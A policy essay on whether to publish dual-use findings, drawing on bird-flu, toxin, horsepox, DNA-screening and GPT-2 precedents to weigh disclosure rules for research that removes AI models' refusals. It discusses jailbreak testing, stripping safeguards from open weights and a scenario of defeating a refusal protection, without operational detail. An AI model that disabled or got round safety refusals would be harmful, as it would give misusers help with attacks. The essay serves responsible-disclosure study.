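Researchers call work dual-use when its results can be used for both protection and harm. A paper about a dangerous virus, for example, may help health officials prepare for an outbreak, but it may also help someone cause one. Biologists often have to decide what to publish about threats that can't be patched the way software can. OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2019 over a model that wrote unusually convincing text.

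In these cases, withholding information worked best when a gatekeeper could keep dangerous knowledge or materials from people likely to misuse them. It also helped if the defenders were few enough to tell privately and if the information was hard to rediscover.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In autumn 2011, Science and Nature were each considering a paper on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but kills more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted the paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the one to Nature. Both had produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals.

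The US government had helped fund both studies. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, whether the journals should publish them. On 20 December 2011, officials announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials passed this non-binding advice to the authors and editors, and said they were working on a secure way to share the missing details with people who had a legitimate need for them.

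The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints a statement in which the board's members explained their unanimous recommendation, which they called unprecedented in the life sciences. They accepted that scientists normally publish enough detail for others to replicate their work, but thought the possible harm was too great in this case.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers agreed to suspend this kind of experiment for 60 days. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They then revised both papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March.

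The board then reversed its position. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the details to help laboratories that watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Those laboratories depend on countries sharing samples, and the majority worried that countries would cooperate less willingly if the United States appeared to be hiding useful results.

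The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus. They were also less hopeful about the benefits, since existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch such a virus before it spread. Both groups weighed the risks and benefits but disagreed about what the experiments had shown and how soon anyone could use the results.

The board's members agreed on the critical need for a way to share sensitive results with selected people. Officials had promised one in December, but it still did not exist in March, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. The board's original compromise depended on such a system, because without one a redacted paper would have kept the details from laboratories that might have used them.

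The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, accepted the new advice in April. Its director, Collins (2012), noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the Dutch government was still conducting its own review. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch were using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to Science. They granted him a licence at the end of the month. A National Academies timeline dates the publication of Kawaoka's paper to 2 May and Fouchier's to 22 June.

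The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. Cossins reports in *Bird Flu Research to Resume* that 40 researchers ended it in January 2013, arguing that it had achieved its aims in some countries and was close to doing so in others.

The review delayed Fouchier's paper until about six months after the first recommendation but withheld little of its content. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in September 2011, so redaction could have kept only the methods secret. The delay gave the authors time to correct a misunderstanding about how dangerous their viruses were, and gave governments time to write new rules.

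The board also complained that it had become involved far too late. It wanted scientists to identify such risks early in a project, before they had finished a manuscript. This is good advice for interpretability too, since a researcher who plans to disable a safeguard as a test can foresee the risk before she starts.

### A withheld toxin sequence and a reconstructed virus

In October 2013 the Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers on what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Its discoverers, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health, left out the toxin's genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. The editors agreed to the omission after consulting government agencies. Barash and Arnon planned to release the sequence once doctors had a treatment.

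This omission was far smaller than the one NSABB had proposed for bird flu. Readers learned that the toxin existed and how the researchers had identified it. The condition for ending the secrecy was also sensible, because scientists could realistically expect to produce the defence it required.

Within about two years, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing standard antitoxin neutralised the new toxin. Secrecy may have slowed this finding, since few outside laboratories could examine the toxin. Given what they knew in 2013, the discoverers had good reason to be careful, but the people best placed to correct them lacked the information.

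A similar condition could suit a finding about how an unreleased model refuses requests, because the developer might produce a defence within months, but it would not suit a finding about a model people have already downloaded.

David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that has apparently died out in nature, from commercially produced DNA. Evans told a WHO committee about the work in 2016, and the press reported it the following summer. Other journals declined the paper, but PLOS ONE published it in January 2018 after its dual-use research committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

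The team said it wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine and argued that the result should surprise no one, since scientists had rebuilt a smaller virus in 2002. Critics replied that adequate vaccines already existed and that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox itself. They also objected that a successful demonstration removes doubt, even for readers who could have guessed that the method would work.

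The paper's publication history shows that one journal's refusal achieves little when many others could publish the work. US rules on federally funded research did not apply, because an American company had paid for the research and a Canadian university had carried it out, and no journal could stop another from publishing it. Interpretability researchers have even more outlets, because they can post a paper online without an editor's approval.

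### US oversight in late 2026

The US government now tries to stop the most dangerous experiments before they begin. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. One of the seven is reconstructing an extinct agent, so the ban could cover a federally funded project like the horsepox one.

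An independent body must review research that might produce such a result, and should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and their institutions must certify the applications. Those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy replaces one from 2024 and the older oversight rules that grew out of the bird-flu dispute.

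The policy's section on publication is short and mostly voluntary. If a journal asks about sensitive details, authors must describe their precautions and any conditions attached to their funding. Journals "should consider" setting up special reviews. A project's safety plan may require researchers to warn a publisher before submitting a paper, but the policy creates no general power to block papers. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, adds that the government does not intend to impede publication.

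The new system was not fully working when officials announced it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) notified scientists in late July that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. Detailed guidance was due within 120 days, by mid-November.

The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take new legislation. Purely computational work is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (16 November 2026) noted that the United States still had no single law on biological safety and security.

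A funding rule of this kind would do little to control interpretability research, because companies and private donors pay for much of it and someone with a downloaded model and a rented computer does not need a grant. Laboratory biology is easier to supervise because it requires specialised buildings, trained staff and materials from outside suppliers.

### The Paraphrase Project

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and investigate anything suspicious. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that in autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to worry that people could use freely available AI design tools to rework a known toxin so that the screening software no longer recognised it.

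Horvitz tried this with Bruce Wittmann, also of Microsoft, and the protein designer David Baker while preparing for a workshop that October. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent redesigned versions of one toxin to four DNA companies for screening. Virtually all of the versions passed. The researchers never made the proteins, so they did not know which versions would have been toxic.

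This case is the closest precedent for a finding that can disable a safeguard. The researchers found a way past a safeguard using software that nobody could recall because people had already downloaded it. But the safeguard was on the suppliers' computers, where a few companies could improve it.

The Microsoft researchers therefore approached those companies privately. The contributors listed in Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* include employees of DNA suppliers, developers of screening software and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Together they tested the software on thousands of redesigned proteins and wrote upgrades to it. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, DNA companies around the world received the fix.

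The team posted a preliminary paper in December 2024, and the final version appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz describes a great improvement in the software's ability to recognise altered proteins. On average, the upgraded programs flagged about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The software failed almost completely in the first test in 2023, but that test used a different and much smaller set, so it is only a rough baseline.

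#### Who can see the sensitive material

The Science paper explains the weakness and reports the results, but it leaves out the redesigned sequences and some of the code. IBBIS holds this material in tiers according to how dangerous it is. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they may use the material and whom they may tell about it.

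The arrangement also lets IBBIS release material once it is no longer dangerous, and lets another organisation take over if IBBIS closes. NSABB had asked for something like this in 2012, but no leading journal had a working example until a private organisation produced one 13 years later.

Managed access still depends heavily on trust in the organisation that grants it. An IBBIS employee co-wrote the paper, so an outsider who wants to challenge its findings has to apply to an organisation with a stake in them. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but a committee with no connection to the research would be more reassuring.

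The withheld material is probably easier to protect than the code for removing refusals. An outsider could use the same public design tools, but without access to the companies' screening software, he would not know which designs escape detection. Testing the designs by submitting real orders would expose him to the people trying to catch him, a risk that someone removing a model's refusals at home does not face.

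#### Suppliers outside the system

Upgraded software protects only against orders placed with companies that use it. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy meant to make screening more consistent. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a federal standards agency will check that screening services work, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

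Scientists with federal life-science funding will eventually have to buy DNA from suppliers on the approved list, but other buyers will not. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close this gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, a group that included AI companies, biotechnology developers and some DNA suppliers had already asked legislators to make screening mandatory.

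Less careful hosts of open-weight models leave a similar gap. But unlike people who run models at home, DNA customers need a supplier unless they own a machine that makes DNA. The new policy also covers federally funded purchases of those machines.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 and published a small version, but held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news stories. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

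Critics disagreed with the policy for different reasons. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted the dangers but argued that they made openness more important, because researchers needed the models to develop defences.

A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that researchers could study the threat. The team published the code but used a simple form of managed access for the larger versions, giving them only to researchers who asked by email for several months.

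Grover could also help to recognise machine-written text, but the team found that a forger with access to the detector could discard the articles it caught, leaving ones that were harder to detect. The team could restore some of the detector's accuracy by training it on many of the remaining articles, but a defender would first have to obtain them.

#### Two replications

OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked, so other people could try to build their own. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built one and intended to publish it. After discussing it with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he had come to think that a habit of caution would be valuable when more powerful models arrived.

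Leahy's restraint delayed a public copy by about two months at most. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a model the same size as the full GPT-2, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same, which in their view made partial publication futile. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay was much longer than the month or so he considered usual for software flaws.

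The students showed that the secret could not be kept for long, although the $50,000 cost would still have deterred most pranksters. By publishing their copy, they removed that cost for everyone else, much as people who upload modified models do.

#### What the delay achieved

OpenAI used the time to work with several universities, whose researchers studied how believable people found the model's writing and how extremists might adapt the model. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output in its own tests. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

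This does not show that the delay prevented misuse. Propagandists may have had little use for a model whose output often became incoherent, and nobody could reliably count the fake text they produced. A comparable model was public for the last 11 weeks of the delay, so withholding the original can have achieved very little during that time.

The delay was more useful as practice. OpenAI could compare each version with the last and stop if it found serious misuse, which would have been impossible if it had published everything in February. OpenAI also had sole control of the finished model it was holding back. An interpretability researcher studying someone else's public weights can withhold only her description of how they work.

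### Where a safeguard-disabling finding fits

A finding about a model's safeguards can resemble either the Paraphrase Project or the horsepox paper, depending mainly on whether the developer has published the weights.

| Case | Gatekeeper | Few enough defenders to tell privately | Secret that could be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | Funders, two journals and the Dutch government | No, laboratories in many countries | The methods, for some months |
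| Botulinum toxin | The discoverers and one journal | Yes | Yes, for a while |
| Horsepox | None with enough reach | No | Not for long, since the approach was known |
| Paraphrase Project | DNA suppliers, and IBBIS for the data | Yes | Partly |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, until others copied the model | No | About six months |
| Finding about an unreleased model | The developer | Yes | Usually for weeks, perhaps longer |
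| Finding about released weights | None for private copies | No, apart from hosts and developers of new models | Seldom for long |

A finding can have all three advantages before the model is released. Outsiders may still find the same weakness in an older model, so the finding is most likely to stay secret when it depends on something new in the unreleased model.

Most of this disappears after release. The people who could develop better defences are as scattered as the influenza laboratories were in 2012, and interpretability has no widely used equivalent of IBBIS to decide which of them should see the details.

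Some forms of misuse can still be stopped after a model has given its answer. A person who gets help with a biological weapon from a modified model must still make something physical, and a DNA supplier that screens orders may stop him. Screening doesn't depend on which model he used or how its refusals were removed, so better screening reduces the harm from modified copies that nobody can recall. Fraudulent emails and malware have no comparable checkpoint, because the model's answer may be all the person needs.

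## Competing rules for deciding what to publish

People who argue about publishing dangerous findings usually favour one of four rules. The first is to publish by default, the second is to warn the developer and wait briefly before publishing, and the third is to share the details only within a trusted group. Under the fourth, the decision that matters is whether to release a model's weights, and researchers shouldn't have to protect a safeguard everyone expects to fail. Hardly anyone has written such a rule for findings that can disable safeguards. Most proposals concern jailbreaks, software flaws or model releases, and applying them to these findings takes some guesswork.

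### Publication by default

If a safeguard stops working once people understand it, anyone about to rely on it should know. The related security engineering principle of open design holds that a system's security should never depend on hiding how it works. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) applies this principle to threat models, which list the attacks a company expects and its defences against them. A company that is nervous about publishing one has probably found something that needs fixing. Once publication becomes normal, customers can also see which products depend on secrecy.

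*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) extends the argument to AI. Software researchers faced legal threats and hostility for years, and that conflict produced today's disclosure processes. AI researchers are now under similar pressure, and some have been told to redact parts of their work. Discouraging them may keep some findings from being published, but it will not stop others from looking for the same weaknesses.

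Open-weight developers tell their customers little about how durable their safeguards are. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six described at least briefly how the developer had selected training data for safety. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model, and none of the ten mentioned training to resist tampering. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it, but a customer could not tell. The researchers also think private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models, so they want research methods and evaluations, as well as weights, to be open.

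The best reply is that open design works because something else stays secret. A lock maker can publish its design because each customer has a different key. An open-weight model has no such secret, since anyone can download all of it, and an attacker may lack only an understanding of which part to change. *Publish Your Threat Models!* argues for publishing documents that describe how a company has secured a product without explaining how to break it, but an account of how refusal works often also explains how to disable it.

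The case for publishing by default is therefore strongest for the finding that a safeguard is weak and for measurements of how weak it is. A bank choosing a model needs to know that someone can remove the model's refusals in an afternoon, but it doesn't need the code for doing so.

### Notice and a short wait

Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the most detailed recent case for this rule, though they write about jailbreaks. They want to restore the older security custom of an embargo lasting at most a few months. They warn that researchers who distrust the official process will sometimes publish without warning anyone, whether for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick repair. Researchers can more easily accept a short, predictable wait than an open-ended one.

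Some interpretability researchers hold a similar view. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers work with developers on a fix before publishing detailed analyses of how deployed models fail. Its senior advisers include Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases open models, so support for this rule extends beyond companies with closed models to protect.

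Delaying publication is useful only if someone acts during the delay. The advice in *Understanding AI from the Inside* assumes that developers can fix the problem, but they can't fix copies people have already downloaded. The survey also suggests that developers should test their systems before deployment against attackers who know everything about the safeguards. A developer who had done that properly would learn little from a private warning about one more attack.

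Notice is also unnecessary when a finding is already known, as Owiredu-Ashley decided about the jailbreaks in *ADVERSA*. This exception is sensible if the researcher checks that the weakness is familiar to the people who would have to respond, not just to other specialists.

### Sharing within a trusted group

This idea began in AI safety with a different worry, that interpretability would speed up AI capabilities. Several safety researchers debated this in 2023. People who understood how networks worked might design better ones, which could leave less time for safety research. Some proposed showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Others hoped for a network across organisations whose members would share results freely and promise not to use them to build stronger models. Opponents replied that secrecy would hold back a young field, and that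 interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities so far.

Their proposals concerned the pace of AI progress and were not designed to keep people from disabling safeguards. This difference affects who belongs in the group. A group trying to avoid faster progress would keep its insights away from engineers who build stronger models, but one trying to repair safeguards has to include many of those engineers because they work at the companies that can make the repairs.

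Recent examples are more practical. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test of more than 60 common jailbreaks on four companies' flagship models. The public version names the two models that resisted every jailbreak tested and the two that did not, but leaves out operational details. The companies saw the full version before publication. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request it by giving their name, organisation and intended use. Maple and colleagues recommend a similar division for benchmarks.

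Companies also have their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an agreement among members to share safety information, and they want the Forum to publish how much members use it. Even if members use it a lot, a small open-weight developer outside the Forum benefits only if a member thinks to tell it.

The main objection to sharing findings only within a trusted group is that it leaves out people who could help. Groups can also become too comfortable with their own conclusions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot review of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. One person coded this small sample, and only two of the papers were about interpretability, so the review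 gives a rough impression at best. Navaie proposes giving restricted material to outsiders who will try to replicate the result. A group that does this is much easier to defend than one that only warns its members.

### Making release the decision that matters

According to this view, the developer created the danger when it published a capable model whose refusals anyone could remove. Researchers can't keep that weakness secret for long, and asking them to try distracts from the developer's choice.

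Özcan and colleagues, at a governance think tank in Brussels, want developers to open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They object that one company may consider a model too dangerous to open while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers. Small models for learning would have open weights, models for research would have controls that tighten as capability rises, and the most capable models would not be available for public download. If hostile retraining removed a model's safeguards, the model would get the narrowest access in its tier, or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence.

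That test would need a threshold, because enough retraining can undo any safeguard and a simple pass or fail would fail every model.

OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss is the clearest example from a developer. In its worst-case tests, OpenAI assumed an attacker had at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and it reduced the model's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A later paper on removing gpt-oss's refusals would not undermine the decision to release it, because OpenAI had already assumed that people would remove them.

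OpenAI also had to decide how much of its own attack to publish. It kept the retrained weights private but described the retraining in general terms, judging that the value of openness about the process outweighed the small help it gave attackers.

None of these works gives researchers a rule for deciding what to publish, but they imply fairly clearly that a developer shouldn't make a release that is safe only while nobody understands the safeguard.

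Supporters of open weights respond that strict release rules also harm people. Toh and Jain themselves list private use on local machines, independent auditing and support for neglected languages among the benefits of open weights. They also note that a US government review in 2024 found too little evidence to justify restrictions then. Casper and colleagues warn that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate power.

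A bigger problem for the researcher is that developers will sometimes release a dangerous model anyway. Blaming them may be fair, but she still has to decide whether to publish the easiest way to misuse the model.

### Who should decide

Each of these rules requires someone to judge whether a weakness is new, how dangerous it is and how long to wait before publishing. Everyone who might make these judgments has something to gain from a particular answer.

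**Authors** know the work best and can decide quickly, but they also want credit for it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of these, 31 acknowledged that the work could help attackers, but only 7 of those 31 included a specific countermeasure, such as reporting a vulnerability, restricting access or giving defenders advice about language models. Acknowledgement was also more common in papers that released their code or prompts (70%) than in those that withheld them (44%), perhaps simply because authors who plan to release something feel more obliged to discuss the risk. Attack research differs from interpretability, but researchers in both fields have much the same career incentives.

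**Conferences** are independent of the authors and can withhold prestige, but they usually see a paper after the work is finished, and often after it is online. In the same review, the preprints discussed ethics and dual use about one and a half times as often as the peer-reviewed papers, and all the coordinated disclosures and restricted releases came from preprints. The numbers are small, and page limits might explain some of the difference, but these results provide no evidence that peer review makes authors more careful. A conference checklist is also a weak filter if authors can answer, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* did, that interpretability poses no such risk.

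**An ethics board** could examine a finding before publication. Navaie proposes a committee with at least the lead researcher, an unaffiliated safety reviewer and an outside expert. To restrict a result, they would have to record:

- who might misuse it, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or limited access would reduce it
- how much they will release
- when they will reconsider

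They would sign a public log entry, and anyone could appeal to a new committee with at least half its members from outside the first.

This is the most complete procedure proposed, but it has gaps. The lead researcher helps to judge her own work, and a company can sometimes use its internal safety team in place of the outside expert. The committee may also tie its review to a condition instead of a date. If the condition is a fix for weights that people have already downloaded, the review will never happen. Any such committee is also biased toward withholding papers, because people will blame it for a published paper that causes harm but seldom for one it withheld.

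**Companies** have the best information about their models and the strongest motive to delay bad news. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after public criticism. A company's staff may find it hard to object. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they can say. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the disputed clauses restrict criticism for life. Google says it does not apply them to former employees and has changed its contracts for new staff, but researchers want it to change the old ones too. The dispute is about criticism in general, but a company's interpretability team may be the first to discover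 that a safeguard fails, and its members need to be able to say so.

**Governments** can consider harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and they can bind everyone in their territory. They may also want to exploit a weakness or protect their own industry. China's rules show that a requirement to wait for a patch could be a poor fit for this problem. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that since September 2021, vendors have had to tell the industry ministry about flaws in network products within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists, or send them to any foreign organisation except the vendor.

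It is unclear whether these rules would cover a method for removing refusals. If they did, a researcher in China could never lawfully publish a method that had no fix, and could not warn a foreign company hosting the affected Chinese model.

Toh and Jain compare some of the same candidates for deciding who gets access to models. Developers are fast, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have authority, but they move slowly and rely on coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body. For publication, an outside reviewer could do much of that body's work without a new institution. The author and reviewer would decide together after the company had a chance to argue for delay, and neither the reviewer nor the company could extend the wait past a fixed date on its own.

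### One finding in two versions

Suppose a researcher discovers how to remove a model's refusals. In the first version of this case, the model is three years old and not very capable. Her method is a variation on the 2024 result, and dozens of modified copies of the model are already online.

In the second version, a company plans to publish the weights of a strong model in 30 days. It says a new kind of protection will stop people from removing the model's refusals, and it has already published a small demonstration model with the same protection. She defeats the protection on the demonstration model. The company's tests suggest that the strong model would give criminals serious help with hacking if its refusals failed.

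| Rule | Old, weak model | Strong model due in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Publish by default | Publish | Publish now, so that everyone knows before the release |
| Notice and a short wait | Publish, since nobody needs a warning | Warn the company today and publish on a fixed date |
| Trusted group | Publish, since there is little left to protect | Share the method with the company and a few outside testers |
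| Release decision | Publish, since the release is irreversible | Postpone the release unless the model is safe without the protection |

For the old model, the rules lead to the same decision. The researcher might still leave out a convenient tool or an altered model, but she has no reason to delay the paper.

For the strong model, the rules all call for telling the company immediately, but they differ on whether to tell the public too. Publishing the method before the release endangers only the demonstration model and any others with the same protection, because outsiders don't yet have the strong model. The main danger comes if the company goes ahead with the release, because attackers would then have a working method on the first day.

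A private warning is better if the company takes it seriously, because the company can postpone the release and work on a repair while few attackers know where to start. If the company would ignore the researcher, a public warning is better, because customers and officials can apply pressure while there is still time. She probably can't tell which kind of company she is dealing with. Neither is an ideal judge, because the company has promised customers a launch date and she could make her name by defeating a famous protection a month before it.

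A reasonable plan is to warn the company today, ask two or three outside testers to repeat the experiment, and set a publication date about two weeks away. The testers make it harder for the company to dismiss the result as one person's mistake. Even if other people rediscovered the finding four times a year on average, it would have roughly a 72% chance of staying secret for the whole 30 days. If the company postpones the release, she can agree to a longer wait with a fixed end date. If it doesn't, she should announce before the launch that the protection fails, including measurements and the testers' confirmation but not the method.

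The disagreement is sharpest if the company then publishes the weights anyway, because a strong model is public, nobody can recall it, and few people know how to remove its refusals. A supporter of publication by default would release the method so that anyone could build a defence. A supporter of trusted groups would restrict it, because casual misuse of a strong model could do real damage. Both have a good case. She could give the method to people working on defences and to hosts whose customers might exploit it, then publish the explanation a few months later. She should publish sooner if somebody else finds the method, which is quite likely because the demonstration model is available to everyone.

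The right decision would change with the facts of the case. If the strong model's only weakness were already well known, attackers would try the known method on launch day whatever the researcher did, so she should warn the public as well as the company. If the attack were new but worked only on an old, weak model, she would need to check whether any forthcoming model used the same protection, and could publish if none did. If the company had already tested the strong model with its refusals disabled and found it safe enough, she could publish her result as an ordinary paper about a defence that worked less well than hoped.

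If the company had released the strong model a month ago, a warning could no longer change the decision to release it. Most of the reason for telling the company first would be gone, even though the model would be just as dangerous and the attack just as new.
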